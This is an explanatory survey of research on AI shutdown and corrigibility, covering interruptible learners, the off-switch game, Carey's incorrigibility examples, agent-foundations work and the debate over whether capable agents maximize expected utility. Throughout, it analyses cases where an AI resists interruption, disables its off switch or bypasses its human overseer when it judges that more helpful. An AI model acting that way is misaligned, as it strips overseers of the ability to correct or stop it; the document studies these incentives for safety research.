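Whether a robot learns to avoid interruption depends on its learning rule. Suppose a robot can reach its work through a corridor, where people interrupt it half the time. The work is worth 10 if the robot isn't interrupted and 0 if it is. Another route always gives it 7. Q-learning, a standard method, values each state by the best action available in the next one, so it still values the corridor at 10 and the robot keeps using it. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action the robot actually takes, so it learns that the corridor is worth 5 on average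 and the robot switches to the other route. According to Arbital, a small change makes Sarsa interruptible too, by updating it as though the robot had taken the best action. AIXI is also interruptible, because it plans as if its future self will always take the best action.

A Q-learner accepts interruption because it has a wrong model of its own future, whereas an expected-utility maximizer with accurate beliefs would resist it. So some systems that fall short of the expected-utility ideal can be easier to control than one that meets it. But according to Arbital, this error probably wouldn't persist in a more general AI, which could infer from its knowledge of the world that shutdown would interfere with its goals. Orseau and Armstrong also assumed agents that can't modify themselves. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that their guarantee covers only what particular algorithms learn in the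 limit, so it doesn't apply to deployed agents in general.

### The off-switch game

An indifferent agent ignores the information in a shutdown command. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) instead consider a robot that tries to maximize a human's utility but doesn't know exactly what that utility is. If the human reaches for the switch, the robot can infer that she probably expects its plan to go badly.

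The robot moves first. It can carry out its plan without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the human can allow the plan or switch the robot off. The plan has utility *U* for her, which she knows and the robot doesn't, and switching off has utility 0.

Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Switching itself off gives 0. If it waits for a human who never makes a mistake, she allows the plan when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −20. Waiting therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, the highest of the three, so the robot waits.

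Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the robot's incentive to wait as

Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows a plan of utility *U*. In the example, Δ = 6 − 0 = 6. Their main theorem states that Δ is never negative if the human is rational, and is positive whenever the robot considers both good and bad outcomes possible. Even a confident robot benefits from waiting. If it thinks the plan has a 99% chance of being worth +10, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9.

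If the human never makes mistakes, this argument requires much less than expected-utility maximization. If the plan is worth +10, waiting gives 10, the same as acting. If the plan is worth −20, waiting gives 0, the same as switching off. Waiting is no worse than either alternative in any state, so any robot that avoids dominated strategies can choose it.

Expected utility matters once the human can make mistakes. If she makes the right decision with probability *q*, whether the plan is good or bad, then waiting in the first example is worth 6*q* − 8(1 − *q*) = 14*q* − 8. This beats switching off only if she is right more than about 57% of the time. For the confident robot, waiting is worth about 9.6 if she always stops bad plans but also stops 3% of good ones. Acting is worth 9.7, so the robot bypasses her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example where people would want this, which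 is that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

They also prove that a robot with no uncertainty should defer only to a rational human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that a robot must be uncertain to leave its off switch alone when the human is only boundedly rational. But a robot that is too unsure of what its user wants keeps asking and becomes too inefficient to be useful, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes.

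In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth gives two further reasons why an AI might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it did, it might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences. The first reason would apply to an agent that judged options by their worst possible result. Offered the first plan, an expected-utility maximizer would consult a human who was right 99% of the time, but this agent would switch itself off instead, because a mistake by her could lead to a loss of 20.

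### Errors in the robot's own program

The robot in the off-switch game is uncertain about the human's utility, but its uncertainty is always well founded. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens if programmers make a mistake in the part of the system that interprets her wishes. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which an AI tries to maximize a reward that it has to infer from a human's behaviour.)

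In Carey's example, a safe action is always worth 1 to the human. A risky action is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, the system has a sign error and believes that the bad version of the risky action is worth 54 instead of −50. The faulty system takes the risky action whatever she says, because it values both versions at more than 1. This loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the human loses on average whatever she does.

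Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the system decides whether to obey, because a faulty system will calculate that it should carry on. Programming the system to always obey works better. The human can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the system takes the risky one. She gets 1 from a working system and 0 from a faulty one, so with a 90% chance that the system works, she gets 0.9 on average.

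This protection disappears if the system can avoid the situation in which the command works, because the faulty system then does so and the human's expected loss returns. Carey tries giving the system a large reward for shutting down, but a working system then shuts down too and nobody benefits. He also tries a simple form of utility indifference, which sets the reward for shutdown equal to what the system would expect to receive once it reached the button. This works if avoiding the button leaves the system slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings a small benefit, for example because the system can reuse the button's parts. Holtman's agent has the same weakness when disabling the button raises production.

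The theorem about the off-switch game holds under its assumption that the robot's beliefs about the human's utility are correct. Carey objects that people most need a shutdown button when that assumption fails. A system could in principle also be uncertain about its own programming, but to cover every possible error it would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, which he considers computationally intractable. He prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, attached to a system with no incentive to remove it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) argues that the off-switch result applies only to an AI already trying to maximize a human's utility, and that building one is itself a difficult open problem.

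### Private information

Even a robot with no errors may have a reason to bypass a rational human if each knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI helping a woman delete files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether its code is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

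| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks her before running the code. On version 1.0 she expects an average of −1 from running it, so she refuses. On version 2.0 she expects an average of 2, so she agrees. The average over both versions is 1. They can do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits for her only when the code is modern. Legacy code then yields 1 on average, and modern code yields 2.5 because she allows it only on version 2.0. The overall average is 1.75, so their best joint strategy has the AI bypass her half the time.

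The AI has exactly her interests and she makes no mistakes, yet it still doesn't always defer. It could always defer if it told her which kind of code it had, because she would then allow only the two combinations with positive values, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if either the human or the AI can communicate everything it observes, the other can make the decision alone. But giving the human more information, or allowing limited communication, sometimes makes the AI defer less in the best joint strategy. Their model covers only one decision and assumes that asking the human carries no penalty.

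The AI in these games defers to the human only because deferring seems helpful, so it stops whenever bypassing the human seems more helpful. Indifference doesn't depend on the AI sharing the human's goals, but the original method gives the AI no reason to protect its shutdown mechanism or keep its operators informed. Carey and Everitt reviewed both approaches in 2023 and found that no algorithm yet gave systems an incentive to accept correction across plausible toy examples.

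Carey and Everitt proposed judging an agent by its behaviour instead of its incentives. An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it always shuts down on request, makes sure that the human requests shutdown whenever she would expect to be better off with the agent off, and never makes itself so indispensable that shutting it down would leave her with a negative expected utility. They prove that the human's expected utility is never negative with such an agent. They still use expected utility to measure how well the human does, but the agent doesn't have to maximize anything.

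## Agent foundations revises its ideal of rationality, 2016–2023

The textbook expected-utility maximizer knows everything that follows from its beliefs, acts on the world from outside, has a single probability distribution and obeys the independence axiom. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers in agent foundations dropped each of these assumptions in turn, mostly for reasons unrelated to shutdown. Rice and Manheim quote a supporter of the agenda who describes removing such simplifying assumptions as its common theme.

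### Logical induction and uncertainty about mathematics

A perfect Bayesian reasoner can't be unsure about mathematics, a property called logical omniscience. If A implies B, the laws of probability require B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In logic, any statement implies every true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that this digit is a 7. So the reasoner must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, without doing the calculation.

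The usual betting argument for the laws of probability also requires logical omniscience. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* (2016) that a bookmaker can take a reasoner's money just by knowing a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. They weaken this requirement by considering only bookmakers with limited computing time.

"Logical Induction" models the reasoner as a stock market. Every mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it must both buy and sell that share. Each day, a slow process of deduction adds theorems to a public list, and the reasoner sets new prices. A trader is a strategy for choosing trades based on the date and the history of prices. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to plan its trades for day *n* grows no faster than some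 fixed power of *n*.

Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and it gains 50 cents every day after that. A trader exploits the market if its possible net worth is bounded below but not above, across all truth assignments consistent with the theorems listed so far. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit its prices.

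A trader can exploit the market even if its shares never pay out. Suppose a proof shows that at least one of two sentences is true, but neither can be proved individually. If their prices are 20 and 30 cents, a trader who buys ten shares of each spends $5 on a portfolio worth at least $10. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this with a market that pays only when a proof appears. In that market, if neither a sentence nor its negation can be proved, shares in both would be worthless, whereas a logical inductor's probabilities for the two approach a total of 1.

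Sentences can refer to their own prices, so it isn't obvious that suitable prices exist. An example is "Today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents." If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and buyers profit; otherwise it is false and sellers profit. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring trades to change continuously with the price. A trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither at some price in between.

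With this restriction, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices at which a given trader can't make a profit. The algorithm combines budgeted versions of all efficient traders into one large trader that would exploit the market if any of them could. On day *n*, the algorithm sets prices that let this trader gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. These gains add up to no more than $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

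Many other properties follow from this criterion. The prices converge to probabilities that obey the usual laws, and they often become accurate long before a proof appears. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run as its input grows. A logical inductor learns to assign, by day *n*, a probability near 1 that the output for input *n* is one of these numbers, even if computing it would take far longer than *n* days. If the digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to give each distant digit a 10% chance of being a 7.

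### Trust in one's later beliefs

The self-trust theorem says, roughly, that

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*

where ≳ means "at least, with an error that shrinks to zero over time". Suppose a logical inductor currently gives a conjecture a 20% chance of being true. On the supposition that it will later give the conjecture more than 95%, its probability now is at least about 95%. A related theorem says that it never expects its probabilities to rise or fall on average. If it did, a trader could buy shares that were expected to rise and sell them later.

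Sentences about the later belief itself are an exception. Let φ be "My later probability for φ will be below 0.5." If the later probability is 0.5 or more, φ is false, so the inductor shouldn't trust that later belief. The formal theorem allows for this by replacing the sharp threshold at *p* with a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1.

Because this trust is approximate and grows with experience, it avoids the Löbian obstacle, which prevents a consistent theory from proving that everything it proves is true. A logical inductor that reasons about arithmetic learns to expect that no proof up to a given length leads to a contradiction, and that length can grow as fast as any computable function of time. But it never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent.

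Logical induction's guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take, and its algorithm is impractical. It also assigns probabilities without making decisions. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy adds that a logical inductor learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, while an efficient agent would choose which calculations to run. Some imperfection is unavoidable because, as Garrabrant and colleagues note, no computable method can both approach consistent probabilities and become certain of every general claim as more of its instances are confirmed.

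Logical induction keeps probabilities, expected values and the idea that a rational agent can't be exploited without limit. An agent could still choose the action with the highest expected value. Logical induction also gives approximate coherence a precise meaning: the reasoner can make mistakes as long as no efficient trader can profit from them without limit.

### When the agent is part of the world

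*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two agents. Alexei is playing a video game that maps button presses to pictures, so he can work out what each sequence of presses would lead to and choose the best one. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, and her choice is one of the facts about that world.

Emmy therefore faces the problem that Soares and Fallenstein raised about deterministic programs. If her model of the world includes her own program, the model may already imply which action she will take, in which case the expected utility of any other action is ill-defined.

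Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and knows that it gets whichever bill it takes. Before choosing, it looks for proofs about what each action leads to. If it proves that taking the $5 leads to more money, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

Let P be the claim "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0." Suppose the agent finds a proof of P. Its program then makes it take the $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P. If it searches long enough, it finds the proof and takes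 the $5.

Thinking longer doesn't help, because the proof contains no mistake. Probabilities don't help either if the agent is certain it won't take the $10, because the probability of getting $10 given that it takes the $10 is then 0/0, which is undefined.

A little uncertainty about what the agent will do may not solve the problem. Suppose an agent always takes the left path but knows that a cosmic ray could damage its circuits and send it right. Going right then has a well-defined expected utility, but the estimate comes entirely from cases in which the agent is malfunctioning. The agent may keep going left only because it associates going right with being broken.

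Forcing the agent to try each action at random gives it better evidence but can also mislead it. For example, suppose the agent is applying for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its program. The agent might benefit from an occasional random theft because the interviewer can't predict it. If its policy were to steal, it wouldn't get the job, so the results of random thefts don't show what would happen if it stole regularly.

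Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that, even for a trivial choice, we lack a satisfactory definition of what would happen if the agent took the other action. They aren't predicting that advanced AI will pass up $10. The right answer seems obvious to us because we describe the problem from outside and leave the agent's action open. People inside such situations also seem to manage, so human decision-making must involve something that the theory doesn't yet capture.

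Emmy is also smaller than her world, so she can't store a complete model of it. Bayesian reasoning usually assumes that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. Without this assumption, she can still predict almost as well as her best hypothesis. If she initially gives that hypothesis a probability of 1/8, her total prediction loss exceeds its loss by at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. But her beliefs may oscillate forever. The known results about AIXI's actions, unlike those about its predictions, also require the true environment to be among its hypotheses.

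Demski and Garrabrant keep the aim of choosing the action that best serves a goal, but they don't yet have a definition of "best" that works for an agent that is part of the world. They also still treat corrigibility as a matter of overcoming an agent's incentive to resist changes. Their work gives a reason to be cautious about relying on approximation, because Emmy's problems differ in kind from Alexei's. A theorem about Alexei may therefore not apply to her, however closely she approximates his way of maximizing.

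### Planning for the worst of several distributions

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which she first described in 2018, aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. She wants researchers to be able to prove that an AI design is aligned under stated assumptions, just as cryptographers prove that a protocol is secure. She starts from AIXI and tries to fix its weaknesses, including its impossible computing requirements and its lack of guarantees in any particular environment.

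One obstacle to such guarantees is that some mistakes are permanent. If one of two doors leads to a good place and the other to a bad one, with no way back from either, an agent can't learn which is which by trying both. Another obstacle is the one Emmy faces, that the true environment isn't among the agent's hypotheses. Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism addresses this second problem by replacing the single probability distribution with a set. In its simplest form, the agent chooses

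*a** = argmax(*a*) min(*P* ∈ *C*) EU_P(*a*)

Here *C* is the set of distributions and EU_P(*a*) is the expected utility of action *a* under distribution *P*. The agent chooses the action whose lowest expected utility across *C* is highest.

Suppose a farmer thinks the chance of a wet season is either 20% or 70% and has no view on which figure is more likely. Rice is worth 10 in a wet season and 0 in a dry one. Millet is worth 0 in a wet season and 10 in a dry one. Renting out the field is worth 4 either way.

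| | 20% chance of a wet season | 70% chance of a wet season | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Millet | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Renting out | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The farmer rents out the field. An expected-utility maximizer with the same three options would never do this, because whatever single probability it gave to a wet season, one of the two crops would be worth at least 5.

If the true chance is anywhere between 20% and 70%, each crop will be worth at least its lower value on average. A hypothesis can therefore describe part of the world and leave the rest open, so it suits an agent too small to model everything. But a set that is too wide makes the agent too cautious. If the farmer considered every probability from 0 to 100% possible, both crops would score 0.

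Kosoy's full theory uses more general objects than sets of distributions. Its rule for updating these objects keeps an agent's plans consistent over time, and the theory can represent environments in which something predicts the agent's choices. By 2023, Kosoy had analyzed learning for a simple class of repeated choices but had not yet extended the analysis to reinforcement learning in general.

Infra-Bayesianism keeps the utility function, and Kosoy lists expected utility as a "nonproblem". She considers theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's evidence for it, though not proof. She sees stronger evidence in the amount of successful theory built on it, including control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning. She thinks critics should offer a better alternative or a concrete problem that expected utility can't solve.

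She also points out that infra-Bayesianism can be rewritten as an expected-utility model in which the agent plays against an opponent, Murphy, who picks the worst distribution. This preserves the older theory's mathematics but not all its predictions. Murphy picks a 20% chance of a wet season if the farmer plants rice and a 70% chance if the farmer plants millet, so no fixed belief about the weather explains the farmer's decision to rent out the field.

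Omohundro's argument about the chess robot still largely holds after this change. If disabling the off switch raises the robot's expected number of wins under every distribution in its set, it also raises the lowest expected number, so a robot that plans for the worst case would disable the switch too.

The independence axiom no longer holds. Suppose the farmer can toss a coin to choose between rice and millet. The toss is worth 5 under both distributions, so the farmer prefers it to either crop. An expected-utility maximizer never strictly prefers a coin toss between two options to both options, because it values the toss at the average of their values.

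### Geometric rationality and fair coin tosses

Scott Garrabrant rejected independence directly in a series of posts on geometric rationality that began in 2022. The basic change is to combine values with a geometric mean instead of an ordinary average. For two parties with equal weight, this means maximizing

√(E[*U*₁] × E[*U*₂])

where *U*₁ and *U*₂ are their utility functions. Maximizing this is the same as maximizing the product of their expected utilities, a rule known as Nash bargaining.

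Suppose a couple chooses a holiday by maximizing the product of their expected utilities. The seaside is worth 10 to her and 1 to him, and the mountains are worth 1 to her and 9 to him. The product is 10 for the seaside and 9 for the mountains. If they toss a coin to decide, she expects 5.5 and he expects 5, for a product of 27.5, so they toss the coin. If they maximized the sum instead, they would choose the seaside, which totals 11, against 10 for the mountains and 10.5 for the toss.

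This choice violates independence. The couple ranks the seaside above the mountains, so a 50% chance of each should be worse than a certain seaside holiday. Under the product rule it is much better, because each partner now has a fair chance of getting the holiday they prefer.

The violation arises when the rule first averages over chance for each party and then multiplies the results. The parties could also be parts of a single agent. The geometric mean alone doesn't cause the violation, because an agent that maximizes the geometric mean of its own wealth across chance outcomes is maximizing the expected logarithm of its wealth, which is ordinary expected utility.

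If the coin lands on the mountains, the mountains are now worth 9 to the couple and the seaside 10, so if they apply the product rule again, they will ignore the coin. To benefit from the toss, they have to follow the policy they chose beforehand. An updateless agent does this, but an agent that reconsiders after the toss doesn't.

Geometric rationality keeps probabilities and a utility function for each partner. It doesn't need a common scale, because doubling one partner's utilities doubles every product and leaves the choice unchanged, but the choice does depend on which outcome counts as zero. Kosoy regards Nash bargaining as a special case of infra-Bayesianism. The connection is that √(*xy*) is the smallest value of (*tx* + *y*/*t*)/2 over all positive *t*, as if Murphy chose how much each partner's utility counts.

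### The people and institutions up to 2026

Most of this work began at MIRI. *Logical Induction* had five authors, all employed there, as was Demski. Demski and Garrabrant first released *Embedded Agency* in 2018 and substantially revised it in August 2020. In 2022, Rice and Manheim still described MIRI as the main place where people pursued the agenda.

By then, others were working outside it. The organization ALTER announced a prize for work on Kosoy's agenda. Alex Altair began independent research in early 2022. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, he describes working on definitions of optimization and agents, without advisers or teammates. He leaves decision theory to MIRI, and he thinks one more person would usually do more good by helping to slow down AI development than by joining him. He still describes an agent as doing "something like maximizing a utility function".

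In 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities, and its agent foundations team left. Individuals and small groups have continued the research, including Demski, Hsia and Rapoport in their 2025 work on trust.

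## Must capable agents maximize expected utility? The dispute from 2018

The argument that capable AI systems will maximize expected utility, and so behave like Omohundro's chess robot, has three premises:

1. An agent that doesn't fit the expected-utility model is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems won't pursue dominated strategies.
3. A system that fits the model will tend to acquire resources, protect its goals and resist shutdown.

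The first two premises imply that advanced AI systems will fit the model, and the third makes that conclusion a reason for concern. Critics rejected the third premise in 2018 and had rejected all three by 2023.

### A robot that only twitches

An agent can fit the model without being dangerous or even having goals, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). He takes any policy π and builds a utility function from it:

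*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if π(*h*) = *a*, and 0 otherwise

Here *h* is the history so far and *a* is the next action. Suppose a robot's policy is to twitch at every step, regardless of the history. Over ten steps it scores 10, and any other behaviour scores less, so the robot maximizes *U*. It doesn't try to acquire anything, and nobody can exploit it, because it never responds to an offer. The same construction works for an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A".

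A robot that twitches differs from one that tries to twitch as much as possible. Suppose the battery lasts ten steps, but the robot could plug itself in at step 5 and run for a hundred steps in total. Under the function above, twitching until the battery dies scores 10 and plugging in scores 99, so a maximizer of *U* would plug itself in. One commenter noticed this flaw and suggested giving the agent 0 on every step after it departs from the policy. Plugging in then scores only 4. Shah had assumed an agent that runs forever, in which case both versions of the function work.

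All of this is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, because most of their axioms concern lotteries. If an agent can predict everything exactly, the theorem requires only a consistent ranking of outcomes. When the outcomes are whole histories, a ranking can always put the history the agent chose first. In a later comment, Shah described the theorem as a way of writing down choices compactly. Ten outcomes give 45 pairs to compare, and a ranked list of the ten is enough to determine the choice in every pair. Lotteries over the same outcomes give infinitely many pairs, and ten utilities are enough to determine those choices too. But the theorem doesn't limit which outcomes get high utilities, and Shah thinks the risk from AI depends mainly on that.

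The theorem alone also does not justify the common warning that a slightly wrong utility function leads to disaster. Suppose a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which someone stubs a toe. The worst result of that mistake may be a stubbed toe.

Shah concludes that an agent's intelligence alone doesn't imply that it has goals. His robot could even contain an accurate model of the future that never affects its movements. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but that doesn't follow from the axioms. He also expects an AI with an explicit utility function to pursue goals in most cases, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple. He has since said that he thinks people are likely to build goal-directed agents.

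### Agents that already have goals

Vanessa Kosoy accepted Shah's construction but thought he had misread Yudkowsky. She read Yudkowsky as claiming that if an agent is goal-directed, expected-utility maximization is the right way to model it. The twitching robot isn't a counterexample, because it has no goals. Kosoy conceded that this claim has little content unless something restricts the utility function, and she concluded that researchers should look for better assumptions than von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

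Kosoy and Shah disagreed more about whether AI could be useful without having goals. Shah's example was Google Maps, which plans routes for people without trying to acquire resources. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works within a model its programmers supplied, whereas a generally intelligent system builds its own model of the world, and that any good enough model would imply that resources and survival are useful. She added that having a person carry out the AI's plans would make little difference, since someone who follows a plan they can't understand is only an extension of the AI.

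In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez (2019) asks whether the expected-utility model is the best way to predict a system, without first assuming that the system has goals. A short program can predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" again and again. A program based on the expected-utility model would have to model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible movement and pick the one that maximizes Shah's function. It would be much longer and predict no better. For a strong chess program, the expected-utility model can be the simpler way to predict its moves, because it is usually easier to ask what move would help it win than to work through its code by hand.

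On this view, a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it models it as an expected-utility maximizer, or something close to one. The choice of programming language affects the comparison of program lengths by at most a fixed amount. Fernandez expects most systems that pass this test to seek computing power and protect themselves, and he thinks most systems more intelligent than we are will pass it. The third premise needs that last claim, but he leaves the argument for it to another occasion.

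Shah objected that the informal version of the test, which counts a system as goal-directed if treating it as having goals is the best way *you* have of predicting it, covers too much. Some of his relatives can best predict their laptops this way, yet the laptops pose no risk of a takeover. Another commenter objected on practical grounds that you can't find out whether the model fits a proposed AI without working out how the AI would behave, and by then you could check directly whether it would deceive you.

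Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, asked how many goals are like the twitching robot's. According to his theorems, when an agent gives great weight to the distant future, most randomly drawn reward functions favour actions that keep more final states within reach. Suppose shutting down leads to one final state, and staying on leaves a choice of three. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best, so the agent does better by staying on in three cases out of four.

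This calculation makes precise the claim that *most* goals give an agent reason to avoid shutdown, but the result depends on what the rewards are assigned to. If they are assigned to whole histories, and each first action leads to equally many histories, the calculation favours no action over any other. Developers also don't draw goals at random.

### Inconsistency inside the agent

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace agrees with Shah that the axioms don't rule out any behaviour. But she thinks his argument answers the wrong question, because a forecast depends on which behaviours are likely, and the axioms could still make some more likely than others.

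She mainly argues that an agent can be inconsistent even if an outsider can make sense of its behaviour. Her example is an assistant program that buys someone a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership offered. Some utility function fits this sequence, such as one that rewards agreeing to offers. But suppose the program's only internal preferences are for having a membership, having a better one and saving money, and it weighs them differently in each comparison. Then it is wasting money by its own standards. If it can notice this and change, it has a reason to, and its behaviour will change as a result.

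Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit and talk. The other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. From outside, both cars are standing still, but the second couple will probably drive off once they resolve their conflict.

She expects an agent that removes its inconsistencies to behave much as it did before, but with less waste. If it used to treat a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on a figure such as twelve. It is unlikely to start valuing one exact sequence of purchases, and even less likely to start valuing twitching. Since waste makes any goal harder to achieve, agents should on average become more goal-directed as they become more consistent.

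Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. People still make inconsistent choices in Allais's lottery problem, after hundreds of thousands of years in which evolution and culture might have corrected them. It also isn't clear that the pressure applies to a system that has nothing like preferences, only tendencies to act in certain ways. AI Impacts likewise links any movement towards goals to "some minimal initial level of goal-directedness".

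Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who broadly sided with Shah, doubted in 2019 that coherence is a well-defined property of real-world behaviour. A money pump reveals a contradiction only if the agent faces the same options again, and real choices always differ in some way, even if only in their timing, so somebody has to decide which differences count. Grace would look at the agent's internal preferences instead, but that requires a way of finding them.

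Ngo developed his doubts further in a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky. A summary of the debate, which Shah and Yudkowsky discussed at the end of MIRI's published conversations from that year, lists several kinds of AI that Ngo thought might be safer than one that pursues outcomes without restriction. One would state plans without carrying them out. Another would make effective plans but aim at properties of the plans themselves, such as deference to a user. Yudkowsky thought that narrower systems, which rely on long lists of shallow rules of thumb, probably wouldn't become better than people at alignment research.

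### What the theorems say

Everyone in this exchange assumed that some theorem links avoiding losses to maximizing expected utility. In 2023 Elliott Thornley examined the theorems people usually cite and found that none supports the first premise.

| Result | What it says | Does it support the first premise? |
|---|---|---|
| Representation theorems (von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey) | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit an expected-utility model | No: nothing about dominated strategies |
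| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose credences break the laws of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss | No: they constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain conditions behave like probabilities | No: it concerns only beliefs |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities, none of them zero | Only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive |

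The complete class theorem comes closest. The farmer can plant rice, plant millet or rent out the field. Renting is worth 4 in either season, and a coin toss between the crops is worth 5, so renting is a dominated strategy. According to the theorem, any undominated choice is the best one for some probability of a wet season. But these numbers are utilities, so the example already assumes that the farmer can compare every pair of results.

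Thornley thinks the mistake goes back to 2007, when Omohundro overlooked completeness in his argument and so treated preferences without cycles as a full ranking. Suppose an agent prefers A plus a dollar to A, and has no preference between B and either of them. These preferences contain no cycle, but no utility function can represent them, because it would have to give B the same number as both A and A plus a dollar, while giving A plus a dollar a higher number than A.

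Thornley thinks Gustafsson's money pumps don't close the gap. They rest on assumptions about how agents choose, and the money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness. The case for the first premise therefore depends heavily on the money pump for completeness, and Thornley argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself from that pump by following a simple policy.

Shah answered with a small theorem of his own. Suppose an agent has a price for every switch from one possible world to another, and the price is negative if someone would have to pay the agent to switch. Suppose also that no round trip costs it money. If it would pay 2 to move from world 1 to world 2, and 1 to move from world 2 to world 3, it must demand at least 3 to go back to world 1. So at least one theorem derives a form of consistency from the absence of money pumps.

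Thornley accepted the theorem but noted that it rules out only cycles, which is far less than the first premise claims. Shah had noted that the theorem assumes completeness, because an agent with a price for every switch can already compare every pair of worlds. They eventually agreed that avoiding dominated strategies leads to expected utility only if other conditions, including completeness, also hold, but they still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious error. Shah thought that a plain-English description of a theorem needn't list every condition, and that his 2018 objection, that nothing forces an agent to have preferences at all, had already covered completeness.

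### Whether capable agents avoid exploitation

Even if the theorems proved all that people had claimed, the second premise could be false. Bales examines it as part of a broader argument about systems at least roughly as capable as people. He concedes that developers, competition between products and AI systems themselves will all push towards competence, and that this should make systems harder to exploit. But he doubts that it will make them impossible to exploit.

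Successful institutions, for example, can be exploitable. Suppose a company's board votes on three sites for a factory. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one, so its preferences are cyclic even though each member's are consistent. Companies in highly competitive markets still decide by majority vote, presumably because the cycles do little harm or the voting has other benefits. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. One explanation is that a more intelligent agent draws finer distinctions, so its preferences can conflict in more ways. He offers both points only as grounds for suspicion.

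His main argument is that making a system's preferences consistent may not be worth the effort. A money pump harms an agent only if someone knows about the flaw in its preferences, wants to exploit it and has the right goods to trade. That person could often use fraud or threats instead, and satisfying the axioms protects against neither. The effort could have gone into something more useful, such as teaching the system to understand financial markets.

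An inconsistent AI may also have reasons, by its own standards, not to build a consistent successor, which Omohundro's account of self-improvement leaves out. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and designs a successor without the cycle. The successor must lack one of these preferences. If it prefers A to C, it will sometimes pay to exchange C for A, which its designer regards as paying to be worse off.

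Bales also rejects the first premise, but for a different reason from Thornley's. He suspects that the money pump for completeness does work when the aim is only to model behaviour. He objects instead to continuity, which no money pump supports. An AI that regarded infinite suffering as infinitely bad would violate continuity, and it isn't obvious that competence would change this. Researchers could drop continuity and use a weaker model, or keep continuity as a simplification.

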